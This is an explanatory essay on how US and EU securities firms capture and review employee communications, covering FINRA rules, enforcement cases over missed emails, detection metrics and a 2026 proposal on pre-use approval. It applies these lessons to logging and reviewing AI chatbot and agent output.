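# What the Surveillance of Financial Communications Teaches About Automated Review of AI Output

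## How financial firms came to review their employees' messages

Communications surveillance means keeping employees' business letters, emails and chats and checking them for misconduct. US law requires securities firms to do this. They first did it on paper, and now mostly use software to pick out messages for a limited number of people to read. Companies that run AI systems have a similar job, because the systems produce more text than anyone can read and someone has to find the small part that breaks a rule.

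### The regulators and the harms they have in mind

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers, for itself, or both. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has final authority over US broker-dealers, but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of the routine oversight. FINRA is a not-for-profit body, authorized by Congress, that writes rules for its member firms, examines the firms and brings disciplinary cases. FINRA's *serving investors and members* (2024) reports more than 3,250 member firms, with more than 625,000 registered representatives, the licensed salespeople whom most customers call brokers. FINRA cannot change its rules alone. After its board authorizes a proposal, FINRA files it with the SEC for public notice and comment (FINRA, 2026).

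Within each firm, a licensed supervisor called a registered principal is responsible for the review of communications. Principals may delegate much of the reading to unlicensed staff or to software, but they remain responsible for the result.

The most familiar thing reviewers look for is a misleading sales claim. FINRA's content standards require communications to be fair and balanced, and forbid false, exaggerated or promissory statements, so a broker may not tell a customer that a fund cannot fall. Reviewers also look for customer complaints, because the firm must report them to FINRA and a broker who is the subject of one has an obvious motive not to pass it on. They look for inside information too, meaning confidential news that would move a company's share price. A bank that advises on a merger has to keep its deal team from tipping off its traders, and an internal email may be the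 only trace of a leak. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) also lists front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order), rumor-spreading, gifts, money laundering and securities deals that brokers arrange outside the firm among the subjects on which firms should brief their reviewers.

### From every letter to a "reasonably designed" system

Until the late 1990s, the rules were written for paper. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had to review every communication with the public before use, so a supervisor read a broker's letter before it went out, and the firm read the customer's reply before the broker got it. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, required firms to review and endorse all correspondence about soliciting or executing securities transactions, but let them do so after the letter was sent. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations;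 Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1997) describes both sets of rules and explains that email was the reason for giving them up. In May 1996 the SEC had urged both bodies to adapt their review rules to electronic messages.

The SEC approved the new rules on December 31, 1997. The central change, shown in the amended text in NASD's *Notice to Members 98-11* (1998), was to delete the word "all" from the requirement that principals review all correspondence. Firms could instead review a sample, for example by randomly spot-checking email logs. A firm that did not check everything before it was sent had to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that staff followed the procedures. It still had to review some of every representative's correspondence, however experienced the representative was.

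The same amendment broadened the duty. The old NASD rule had covered messages about soliciting or executing transactions; the new one covered correspondence with the public about any of the firm's securities or investment banking business. Three commenters called this burdensome, but NASD kept it, partly because the narrower wording might miss information that a supervisor needs. The amendment therefore allowed firms to read a smaller share of a larger set of messages. NASD postponed the planned February start after commenters raised concerns about incoming mail and about how far a firm had to control the email systems its brokers used. According to the Federal Register (1998), NASD then moved in April to put the amendments into effect, with an exception.

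FINRA was formed in July 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. That December it issued Regulatory Notice 07-59, which gave guidance on how to apply the existing duties, including advice on word lists and random review. One commenter wanted firms to be free to decide whether text messages needed supervising, since surveillance systems generally could not capture them. FINRA replied that the duty to supervise a message depends on its content and audience, whatever its electronic form.

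Rule 3110, in force since December 1, 2014, replaced the separate NASD and NYSE supervision rules and made much of the guidance binding. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a firm must review incoming and outgoing correspondence for complaints, customers' instructions, money and securities, and any subject that other rules single out for review. It must also check internal messages for the subjects that other rules single out. Beyond that, the firm uses risk-based review, which means it decides, under written procedures, how much to check based on the risk of the message, sender or product.

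A firm's supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. One misleading email that the system misses does not by itself show that the design was unreasonable, and a firm with no known misconduct can still fail the standard if its procedures had little chance of finding any. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), a supervisor who uses an electronic surveillance tool is still responsible for any deficiency in the tool's criteria that leaves the system short of the standard.

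Nobody prescribes what percentage of messages a firm must read. FINRA said so in 2007, adding that the amount must be reasonable given the firm's size, business and customers and the circumstances of individual employees. This is presumably because risks vary. A broker with a disciplinary record deserves more attention than a colleague without one, and a firm selling complicated products to retirees carries risks that a firm dealing only with pension funds does not. A single figure would be too high for some and too low for others, and many firms would probably treat it as a ceiling. Without one, however, a firm may first learn from an examiner that it was reading too few messages.

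European law puts more weight on recording than FINRA does, whose tape-recording rule covers only certain firms. Under the EU directive MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, investment firms must record phone calls and electronic messages connected with client orders or with trading on their own account, even if no trade follows. They must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and monitor them periodically in proportion to risk, though again there is no set percentage they must review. The Market Abuse Regulation also requires firms that arrange or execute trades to detect and report suspicious orders, and messages are often the best evidence of what a trader intended. The UK kept both sets of duties after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority enforces them.

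### One email, from capture to decision

Suppose a broker emails a retired customer that a certain note "pays nine percent and can't lose." The firm's system copies the email to an archive as it goes out. If the broker had used a personal messaging app, the firm would have had nothing to review. Regulators call a message sent that way an off-channel communication.

The firm may review the email after it is sent, because a message to one customer counts as correspondence. The same text sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days would be a retail communication, which ordinarily needs pre-use approval, meaning a principal must sign off before it is released. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need this approval.

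A detector, an automated tool that flags text, then scans the archived copy. The oldest kind is the lexicon, a list of words and phrases that trigger a flag. If "can't lose" is on the list, the email becomes an alert, a flagged message waiting for a decision. Most messages match nothing, and no person reads them unless a random sample includes them. FINRA allows a firm to treat the unread messages as reviewed if the surveillance system records that it has checked them.

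A reviewer, the person who reads flagged or sampled messages and decides what happens to them, now opens the alert and the thread around it. If the broker had been joking about a football bet, the reviewer would close the alert. Here the broker has made a promise about an investment, so the reviewer escalates it to someone with authority to investigate or act. Under Rule 3110, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The firm's record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem.

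The principal or the compliance department may then call the customer, correct the claim and discipline the broker. Either may also order a lookback, which is a search of stored messages for similar promises that the original review missed. The customer has already read the email by then. Whoever maintains the lexicon should also check whether it would have caught "there's no downside," since FINRA expects firms to keep re-evaluating whether their procedures work.

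### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three measures describe how well the flagging step works. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 20 are violations, meaning they break the rule the review is meant to enforce. The detector flags 315 messages.

| | Violations | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 300 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,680 | 9,685 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

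Prevalence is the share of all messages that are violations, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations, here 15 of 315, or a little under 5 percent. The 300 harmless messages in the queue are false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, here only 3 percent, but a reviewer still reads about 20 false positives for each real violation.

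Prevalence drives that result. Precision equals

recall × prevalence ÷ [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)].

If violations become ten times rarer and the detector stays as good, precision drops to about half a percent, or one real violation in 200 alerts. Prevalence also varies a great deal with who is writing. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff found fault with about 69 percent of the 1,295 retail communications filed by firms in their first year, compared with 10 percent of the 172,898 that firms filed after they had started using them. These were sales materials, and the rate in everyday email is presumably far lower.

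Recall is the hardest of the three to measure. A firm can calculate precision from its own queue because reviewers have read every alert in it. The five missed violations are among 9,685 messages that nobody has read, so the firm will learn of them only if it checks those messages or a customer complains.

### Output review and its two settings

Output review means that software, people or both check the text an AI system produces, before or after it reaches anyone. FINRA's rules apply directly to one of the two settings in which this happens.

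That one is the regulated firm whose AI system writes to customers. FINRA (2025) lists chatbots, virtual assistants and voice interfaces among the common uses it has seen at member firms. However, FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, reports that firms have concentrated on internal efficiency and use the technology most for summarizing documents and extracting information from them. In answers published in May 2024, FINRA said that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generates them. A chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them, and the firm must supervise them accordingly. The reply about text messages had treated the form of a message as irrelevant, and FINRA's 2024 answers treat its author the same way.

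The other setting is the automated checking that AI developers and deployers do on their models' output. A chatbot company may pass each answer through a classifier that looks for dangerous instructions. A business that gives a model access to its systems may have a second model review the first one's work. FINRA has no authority over this checking unless the company is also a member firm, and the standard applied may be the company's own usage policy.

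As in the example of the 10,000 messages, violations in both settings are rare, detectors are cheap but imperfect, and people can read only a small fraction of the total. Both settings also face the pressure that led NASD to strike out the word "all". In its 2026 proposal, FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated communications as one difficulty with mandatory pre-use approval. Finance can add a long public record of how such review fails, because examiners inspect these systems and regulators publish what they find.

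That record consists largely of failures serious enough to punish, so it is a poor guide to how often review works. Many FINRA cases end in a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent (AWC), a settlement in which the firm accepts sanctions without admitting or denying the findings. Some of the most detailed cases concern alerts about trades, where the queue and the reviewers are much the same as for messages, but the reviewers examine orders instead of text. The people under review also differ from a language model in important ways, such as a broker's knowledge that they can lose their license.

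## Capturing all the text that should be reviewed

A review system can only check text that reaches it. Lexicons, random samples and lookbacks all run on the firm's archive, so none of them can catch a message that is missing from it. The usual tests of the detector leave that message out too. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 15 of 20 violations in 10,000 messages. If the firm actually sent 12,500 messages, and the 2,500 missing from the archive contained five more violations, recall would be 15 of 25, or 60 percent, but measuring it from the archive would still give 75 percent.

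Some gaps are deliberate, as when brokers move to off-channel apps. Many others arise by accident from coding, staffing or outsourcing and can last for years.

### How a message gets into the review system

For email, firms commonly use journaling, in which the mail server copies each message as it sends or delivers it and forwards the copy to an archive. The copy remains even if an employee deletes the original. Chat is harder because the messages usually sit on another company's servers. The chat platform has to export them, through a software interface or as a daily file, and a connector then converts them into the archive's format. Firms mostly buy these connectors from archiving vendors, so a change at the platform or the vendor can break the feed even when the firm has changed nothing.

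Besides storing messages, a firm has to enrol each account in the system that selects messages for review. A new employee may need separate enrolment for email, chat and any other channel. A firm can therefore lose a message, or keep it in the archive but leave it out of the review queue. The second mistake is easier to repair because the firm can still go back and review the archived messages.

### Gaps that lasted for years

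LPL Financial, a brokerage with many representatives who work as independent contractors, made both mistakes. FINRA's *LPL to Pay $9 Million for Systemic Email Failures* reports at least 35 failures of the firm's email systems between 2007 and 2013. Over four years, LPL did not supervise 28 million emails that thousands of representatives sent and received at addresses in their own business names. For seven years, it neither kept nor reviewed 3.5 million messages on Bloomberg, the data and chat service that traders use. When LPL moved to a cheaper archive, it lost access to hundreds of millions of emails, and 80 million of them became corrupted. LPL settled in 2013 without admitting or denying the charges. It paid a $7.5 million fine and set up a $1.5 million fund for customers who had brought claims against it and had probably not received all the emails they were entitled to.

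Nathan's *FINRA*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, describes a patchwork of email systems that had not kept up with the firm's growth. For almost a year, LPL's system could not capture the business-name addresses. LPL then modified the system, but it captured only one such address per representative, and many representatives had more than one. The firm started a project to add the rest but stopped before finishing. At that point, a manager who asked whether the system covered business-name email could truthfully have been told "yes," even though some addresses were still missing.

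TD Private Client Wealth failed to enrol some employees' email accounts for review promptly. FINRA's *Report about TD PRIVATE CLIENT WEALTH LLC* (2025) records a 2023 settlement over about 3.5 million unreviewed emails from 691 employee accounts. The firm's written procedures did not specify how, when or by whom accounts should be added to the review queue, and departments misunderstood which of them was responsible. According to the order, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines TD Private Client Wealth for Email Review Failures* (2023), the firm failed to enrol about 43 percent of employees within five days of their joining. Enrolment took more than a year for at least 34 people and more than five years for at least two.

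TD's only check was to occasionally compare a list of new hires with the queue by hand. Its compliance staff noticed missing accounts in November 2018 and August 2019 and asked the technology staff to add them. Nobody confirmed that the accounts had been added, and some stayed out of the queue until February 2022. The firm did not check whether other accounts were missing until FINRA began investigating. The settlement imposed a $600,000 fine and required a risk-based review of more than nine years of past email.

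After Santander Investment Securities changed its email server in January 2014, a coding error kept some employees' emails from reaching the review platform. FX News Group's *Santander fined for failure to capture 6M emails from employees* reports that the platform missed about 6 million emails from 109 accounts over five years, more than 3,000 a day. By 2018 the error affected over three quarters of the employees whose email the firm had to review. According to FINRA (2021), the firm did not check the volume of email entering the platform for irregularities or compare the addresses it meant to monitor with the emails that arrived. Staff discovered the error while searching the platform for a particular email. Santander then reported itself to FINRA and reviewed a sample of the missed emails.

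ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that Ally Invest Securities failed to preserve about 22.6 million messages with customers between September 2016 and November 2022 because of coding errors and other technical failures in three systems. In one case, Ally had captured messages by copying them to a dedicated mailbox, but it lost the copying feature when it moved to a new record-keeping system. Ally later could not fully answer 39 inquiries from FINRA and the SEC.

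Ally had an enrolment problem as well. In its December 2025 list of disciplinary cases, FINRA (2025) says the firm's procedures did not require staff to connect about 120 group mailboxes, or every account on its customer-service software, to the review system, and did not explain how to verify the connection. As a result, the firm failed to review at least 521,000 messages on time. Shared mailboxes are presumably easy to overlook because enrolment usually starts when a person is hired, and a team can open a mailbox without hiring anyone. Ally found and reported all of these problems itself, though FINRA had warned it about an earlier failure to review messages.

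Small firms have the same trouble. The vendor that archived email for J.K. Financial Services stopped in December 2021 because of technical problems, and archiving did not resume until July 2022. FINRA estimates that the firm failed to preserve or review 1,100 emails from 38 addresses, though only some of the emails were about business. The firm's procedures did not name anyone as responsible for archiving. TD, Santander, Ally and J.K. Financial all settled without admitting or denying the findings.

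These totals are a poor measure of harm because FINRA's summaries count the messages that firms missed without reporting how many were violations. Ally's 22.6 million messages concerned trade executions, fund transfers and other account activity. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits BD With $250K Fine Over Emails, IMs* (2024) covers a fine against H2C Securities for failing to preserve and review more than 1.25 million messages on four platforms, the vast majority of which were mass marketing emails. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* describes an October 2025 letter in which SIFMA, an industry trade group, asked the SEC to stop requiring firms to keep messages that do nothing to protect investors.

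It seems safer for a firm to keep more text than it expects to read and to leave the hard choices for review, when a mistake can be reversed. A firm gains little from archiving lunch plans, but leaving them out requires someone to decide in advance which text is harmless, and firms get this wrong. FINRA found, for example, that Raymond James had unreasonably excluded some staff who serviced customer accounts from its email surveillance.

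### Counting messages at both ends

Simple counting would probably have exposed most of these gaps within days or weeks. The control is called reconciliation. For each channel, the firm compares the number of messages that passed through the platform with the number that the review system received. The first number has to come from the platform's own log, because a count taken from the feed will match the feed even when the feed is broken. A hypothetical firm might get these figures for one day:

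| Channel | Messages on the platform | Received by the review system | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 40,000 | 39,980 | 20 |
| Office chat | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 |
| Bloomberg | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Text messages | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 55,900 | 54,380 | 1,520 |

The review system received 97.3 percent of all messages but none of the text messages. A firm that watched only the total might be satisfied with it and would not notice the missing texts.

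Each shortfall needs a different follow-up. The 20 missing emails may have been sent just before midnight and counted the next day, so the firm can check again tomorrow. For office chat, it should compare lists of accounts. Suppose the platform has 400 active accounts and the review system has 380. If the other 20 belong to recent hires who each send about 30 messages a day, they explain all 600 missing messages, and the firm has TD's problem on a small scale.

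Without the platform's count, the zero for text messages could mean that nobody sent one that day or that the feed had failed. A failed feed also looks like good news to reviewers, because it produces no alerts and shortens their queue. A firm should therefore treat an unexpected zero as a fault until someone has sent a test message and found it in the review system. How soon a firm should suspect a zero depends on its normal traffic. J.K. Financial's missing emails averaged about five a day across all 38 addresses, so one day without email would have meant little, but two weeks without any should have prompted a call to the vendor.

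Totals can also match by accident. One system may count an email to five people once while another counts it five times, and duplicates can offset losses. Matching each message's identification number avoids this but takes more work. Gradual losses are also hard to notice. Santander had not tested whether each new employee's emails reached the platform, which suggests that the error mainly affected accounts created after the server change. If so, the captured share would have fallen gradually as staff turned over, and a chart of daily volume might have looked normal for months. Comparing addresses would have caught the first missing account.

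A larger gap in reconciliation is that it covers only the channels on the firm's list. LPL let representatives email customers through outside advertising platforms, and employees knew that the archive was not receiving those emails, but the firm took no action for at least two years. A platform like that would be missing from the table altogether, rather than listed with a zero. The list therefore has to draw on sources outside the review system: personnel records for people, the mail directory for shared mailboxes, and invoices for software. Nathan likewise advises firms to have procedures for identifying every address and platform their representatives use.

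The gaps at LPL, Santander and Ally each began when the firm replaced a server or an archive. A firm that runs the old and new systems side by side for a few weeks, and reconciles them before switching the old one off, can find such a gap while it still has a complete copy.

### AI text that escapes the log

AI output is in one respect easier to capture than conversation between people. A model generates all of its text on computers that somebody operates, so a complete record is possible. But logging is often set up separately for each application, and one model may serve several. A company may log every answer from the chatbot on its website but not those from its phone line, its internal test page or the overnight job that drafts letters. Like LPL's second addresses, these channels are easy to miss because the main one is being captured.

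Employees also use general-purpose assistants, and those conversations need a separate feed into the archive. Almazora (2026), in *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants*, reports that an archiving vendor has begun pulling employees' conversations with Anthropic's Claude into the compliance archive for supervision. This feed works like a connector for a chat platform, so a firm should expect it to break in the same ways.

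Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, create a less familiar gap. Suppose an employee tells an agent to chase a customer for an overdue form. The agent writes an email, sends it through a tool call (an instruction to another program, here the mail system) and replies, "Done." A log of the chat would contain the request and the reply but not the email, which is the text that needs review. The log therefore has to include what the agent passed to each tool and what each tool returned.

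Products from outside vendors add another gap, because a meeting note-taker or a customer database with a built-in drafting assistant may keep its logs on the vendor's servers. The firm needs a contractual right to those logs and a feed that delivers them. An AI provider may also delete its logs after a few weeks or agree to keep none, but SEC rules require US broker-dealers to keep business communications for at least three years.

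For AI developers, that last arrangement involves a trade-off. Stored conversations contain whatever users typed, including medical and financial details, so there are good privacy reasons to delete them. A developer that stores nothing can still run a detector on each answer as the model produces it, but cannot recheck past answers if it later learns that the detector missed a whole class of violations.

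Reconciliation also suits AI review, because most AI services already count their output for billing. If the provider's meter shows 1,000,000 requests in a month and the review log holds 940,000, the company knows to look for the missing 60,000. If an agent sends email, the company can compare the mail server's count of messages from the agent's account with the number of send instructions in the log. The delivered message is also worth capturing, because templates or human edits may change the text after the model produces it.

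FINRA treats much of this as good practice. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs on an ongoing basis, which may include storing logs of both and tracking which model version the firm used and when. A record of versions makes past output much easier to review. If one version turns out to have misstated a fund's fees, the firm can search only that version's output.

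The 2026 edition of the report warns that when AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, the outcomes can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, and how to track its actions and decisions. For outside products, the effective practices it lists are assessing how vendors use generative AI, keeping an inventory of vendor software with version numbers, and adjusting default settings to meet regulatory obligations. The report creates no new legal requirements, so these are suggestions in addition to firms' existing duties. No 2027 edition appeared to be out by December 5, 2026.

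### Whether prompts, outputs and summaries are business records

Under FINRA's 2024 answers, a chatbot's message to a customer is a communication like any other. The status of prompts, unused drafts and automatic meeting summaries is less clear. The National Archives and Records Administration has addressed the same question for US federal agencies, whose records it oversees. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on how the agency uses it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. Some material used in these ways may still be a short-lived record, which the agency can destroy once it has served its purpose.

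NARA's guidance does not bind brokers, but a test based on use would make sense for them. A meeting summary that an adviser emails to a customer or saves in the customer's file looks like a business record, especially if the adviser later relies on it to show what the customer agreed to. A draft that the adviser deleted unread looks much less like one. Prompts fall in between, because an employee's request to tidy up a paragraph matters little, but a request to make a fund's risks sound smaller is evidence of what the employee intended.

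Whatever the law requires, reviewers may need the prompt to judge a chatbot's answer. If the log shows only "No, that can't happen," a reviewer can't tell whether the customer asked if a transfer could go through on a Sunday or if the fund could lose money.

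## Choosing what to check before release and what to check afterwards

A firm can find a bad message in its archive, but by then somebody may have acted on it. To stop the message, the firm has to check it before release. These checks delay every message they cover, so firms use them for only some messages. For US broker-dealers, FINRA's Rule 2210 determines much of this choice, mostly based on the number of recipients.

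### Three categories and a threshold of 25

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* separates correspondence from retail communications at a threshold of 25 retail customers within 30 days. A third category, institutional communications, goes only to institutional investors, such as banks and insurance companies. *Regulatory Notice 12-29* reduced the categories from six to these three in 2012.

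Only retail communications need pre-use approval, and some of those are exempt. A firm may supervise a post on an interactive online forum the way it supervises correspondence, which usually means reviewing it after it is posted. The firm may do the same with text that neither makes an investment recommendation nor promotes its products or services. The basic content standards apply to all three categories, so a false claim is a violation in any of them.

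Counting recipients makes some economic sense. If a principal spends 20 minutes on an email to 10,000 customers, the check takes about a tenth of a second per customer. Checking 10,000 separate letters at the same pace would take more than 3,300 hours. An error in the mass email also reaches everyone at once. But the number of recipients is a poor guide to the risk for any one reader. For example, a letter urging one retiree to put all her savings into a single bond needs no approval before it goes out.

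The same chatbot can produce all three kinds of text. Its explanation of a fund's withdrawal terms is an institutional communication if only banks can use the chatbot, correspondence if one retail customer asks, and probably a retail communication if 26 ask within a month. Brokers already face the same problem in online meetings. Mondaq's *FINRA 2210 Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation Updates* describes FINRA's examples. A broker's typed answer in a meeting with a few retail investors is correspondence. A file about a new mutual fund, posted in the chat of a meeting with more than 25 retail investors, is a retail communication that the firm must also file with FINRA.

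The broker can count the people in the meeting before posting, but nobody knows in advance how many customers will ask a chatbot about withdrawals. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* says that standard chatbot responses are likely retail communications if they reach more than 25 retail investors a month. By the time a 26th customer asks, the first 25 already have their answers. If the firm wrote the responses itself, a principal can approve the whole list beforehand. A language model, however, words each answer afresh, and it is unclear whether 26 paraphrases of one answer are a single retail communication or 26 pieces of correspondence. The cautious course is to count answers by their substance, since otherwise a firm could avoid approval by having the model vary its wording.

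Institutional text has a similar weak point, because a bank's employee can forward it to a retail customer. A firm must not treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe that someone will forward it this way, but FINRA has clarified that the recipient's ability to forward a message is not enough reason by itself.

### The July 2026 proposal

In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA (2026) proposed a risk-based approach to reviewing retail communications, based on the existing standard for institutional communications. Each firm would write procedures suited to its business, size and structure to determine which categories of retail communication a principal must approve in advance. Research reports for retail customers would still need approval before use, and a firm could choose to keep approving all retail communications in advance.

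Social media is part of the reason. FINRA's guidance requires approval for static content, such as a profile page, but not for interactive content, such as a live exchange of comments. Many posts are now both, because only the author can edit them but anyone can reply. FINRA also doubts that the distinction reflects risk, because a paid influencer who lacks qualifications or has a conflict of interest may mislead people in either format.

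AI also makes the present rule hard to apply. Whether a text needs approval depends on how widely it circulates and whether it promotes anything, and both are hard to determine when a model produces text quickly and in bulk. Commenters had also told FINRA that requiring a principal to sign off fits badly with extensive use of AI for review.

Firms would have to consider eight factors, and could add their own:

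- how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm or broker is with it;
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text, including anyone paid to contribute or endorse it;
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services;
- whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another company;
- whether it appears to be tailored to a particular person or audience;
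- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
- the medium and the method of distribution;
- any history of problems with the firm's or broker's communications about similar products or through similar channels.

A firm that did not review all its retail communications before use would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also have to monitor whether staff followed the procedures, follow up, and show FINRA evidence of all this on request. NASD attached much the same conditions in 1998, when it let firms stop reviewing every letter. Training staff has less effect on text that no employee wrote, so a firm with a chatbot has to rely more on surveillance and has more reason to supervise the model as well as its messages.

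### What the filing data measure

Besides approving retail communications, firms must file some of them with FINRA, whose staff check them against the content standards. A firm in its first year must file whatever it disseminates widely, such as pages on its public website, at least ten days before use. Other firms file mainly material about certain products, usually within ten business days after first use. The proposal gives the results for 2023 to 2025:

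| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year firms | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

The second and third rows are parts of the first. New firms produce nearly all of the difference between the 24 and 10 percent, so it isn't evidence that FINRA requires advance filing for the riskier text. They account for 889 of roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings in the first row. Without them, the rate for advance filings would be about 6 percent, lower than the rate for later ones.

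These figures cover only mandatory filings, so they leave out correspondence, internal messages and most chat. About 87 percent of the later filings concerned funds. Only 593 firms filed anything. Half of them filed eight items or fewer, but the average was 299, so a small number of firms account for most of the total. "Noncompliant" covers technical faults as well as misleading claims. The comparison between new and established firms is only rough, because new firms have to file a wider range of material.

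The data are more useful as evidence about pre-use approval. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a licensed supervisor should already have approved the 10 percent. Human approval evidently misses a good deal. It may still stop far more than it misses, but we cannot tell from the data, because FINRA never received the drafts that principals rejected.

FINRA used the figures to support two opposing changes to filing. One would move fund rankings and comparisons from advance to later filing. FINRA accepts that investors might then act on a misleading claim before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low because the noncompliance rate is 13 percent. That argument is incomplete because the rate doesn't measure how much an investor could lose. A better argument is that other fund material, which firms already file later, has a similar rate of about 10 percent,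 so the special treatment of rankings is hard to justify.

FINRA would tighten the rule for new firms. Their year of advance filing currently starts when their membership takes effect, but on average they first filed 111 business days (about five months) later. Under the proposal, the year would start with the first filing.

### The debate over the proposal

Brokerage firms had been asking for something like this proposal. ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025) reports that the Financial Services Institute, a trade group, asked for a risk-based approach to advertising review and approval. The American Securities Association, another industry body, applauded the proposal in a letter submitted when comments closed on September 11, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

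The International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues professional credentials, makes a fuller case for the change (ICFDT, 2026). It argues that mandatory approval suited firms that produced a countable number of documents, but that at today's volume it gives a routine market commentary the same attention as a sales pitch for a complex product. However, the rule requires a signature and sets no minimum time, so a principal can already spend two minutes on the commentary and an hour on the pitch. The volume itself is a stronger argument, because even two minutes is too long to spend on each of a chatbot's answers.

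The obvious objection is that more misleading claims would reach customers before anyone checked them. FINRA concedes that oversight of some communications may fall, but expects no material loss of protection, because the content standards would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible. But both safeguards already apply today, so they cannot replace whatever protection the advance check adds. There is no evidence yet of how many violations principals now stop. Firms could supply it by counting the drafts their principals reject or rewrite, and FINRA did ask commenters for data.

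A year earlier, NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, had said in general terms that FINRA's modernization should be narrow and targeted and should put investor protection first. Ending mandatory approval for nearly all retail communications is hard to describe as narrow. FINRA could answer that its factors direct attention to the riskiest text, but each firm would decide how to act on those factors.

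The same disagreement arose over a separate amendment to Rule 2210, on whether brokers may show customers projected returns. In 2023 FINRA proposed allowing projections only for a limited group of investors, out of concern that retail investors might misread them or rely on them too much. A later version included retail investors. NASAA shared the original concern and, in *NASAA Calls for Stronger Investor Protections in FINRA Communications Rule Proposal* (2026), refused to support the change without better safeguards in the text of the rule. PIABA, whose members are lawyers representing investors, also opposed the amendment, arguing that projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

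The SEC has since approved that amendment, as *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reported on October 26. If the amendment and the approval proposal both take effect, brokers could send retail customers projections that the old rules barred, and the firm's procedures would determine whether a principal saw them first. The factor on performance data should lead a careful firm to keep requiring a principal's approval before projections are sent. FINRA could settle the matter by making that approval mandatory, as it plans to do for research reports.

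Some supporters of the proposal doubt that firms could apply it as written. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, asks whether a firm would have to review every podcast or AI-generated item to work out its risk category, or could rely on a documented sample. If a person had to read everything just to sort it, the firm would save little work. A firm can avoid some of that reading by sorting whole channels, so that everything from its marketing tool goes to a principal and everything from its password-reset assistant does not. But a customer may ask the password assistant which fund to buy. Software can sort individual messages instead, but any recommendation it fails to recognise goes out without an advance check. The firm therefore needs to measure its sorting's recall, the share of recommendations it catches, for example by sampling the lower-risk text.

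ICFDT complains about the factor on the preparer's qualifications. A supervisor can see from the text whether it contains performance data, but often has only an influencer's word for their expertise. Authorship of AI text is spread across a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step. ICFDT wants FINRA to say that the factor then applies to the person who validated the output, and that firms should record who that was. It also suggests giving more weight to credentials that an outside body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT sells such credentials, as its letter discloses, but recording who validated the output is sensible regardless. The system's record of past errors is probably a better guide to the text's reliability than anyone's credentials.

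Firms would also lose a simple defence. *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a firm can now meet the approval requirement by obtaining a principal's sign-off. Under the proposal, compliance would depend on whether the firm's whole framework was reasonable. For that reason, some firms may keep requiring sign-off on everything, especially small ones that produce few advertisements.

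No decision on the approval proposal appeared to be public by December 5, 2026. The current rule remains in force, because FINRA would still have to file a final version with the SEC, which would seek its own comments.

### Four AI outputs under both rules

The table sorts four typical outputs of a broker's AI system, assuming that the customers are retail and that the proposal takes effect unchanged.

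| Output | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot states an account fee | Correspondence, or a retail communication if more than 25 customers get it; no pre-use approval if it promotes nothing | Firm decides for retail communications; later review is likely |
| Recommendation to one customer | Correspondence; no mandatory pre-use approval | No change |
| Marketing email to 10,000 customers | Retail communication; pre-use approval | Firm decides; several factors favor approval |
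| Summary of a meeting for staff | Outside the three categories; internal review under Rule 3110 | No change |

A small change in wording can move the fee answer into a different category. "The annual fee is $40" only gives a fact, but "The annual fee is only $40, less than most brokers charge" also promotes the firm and makes a comparison. The second version would therefore need approval if more than 25 customers received it. A model may add such a phrase without being asked.

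The recommendation is the most troubling case, because it can do the most damage to one person and neither version of the rule requires anyone to approve it first. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest does separately apply to recommendations that brokers make to retail customers. If the chatbot gives many customers the same recommendation, the text probably becomes a retail communication, and several of the proposed factors would then favor requiring approval first. A prudent firm would probably act before a 26th customer received the recommendation. It could stop the chatbot from making recommendations or pass each one to a licensed employee.

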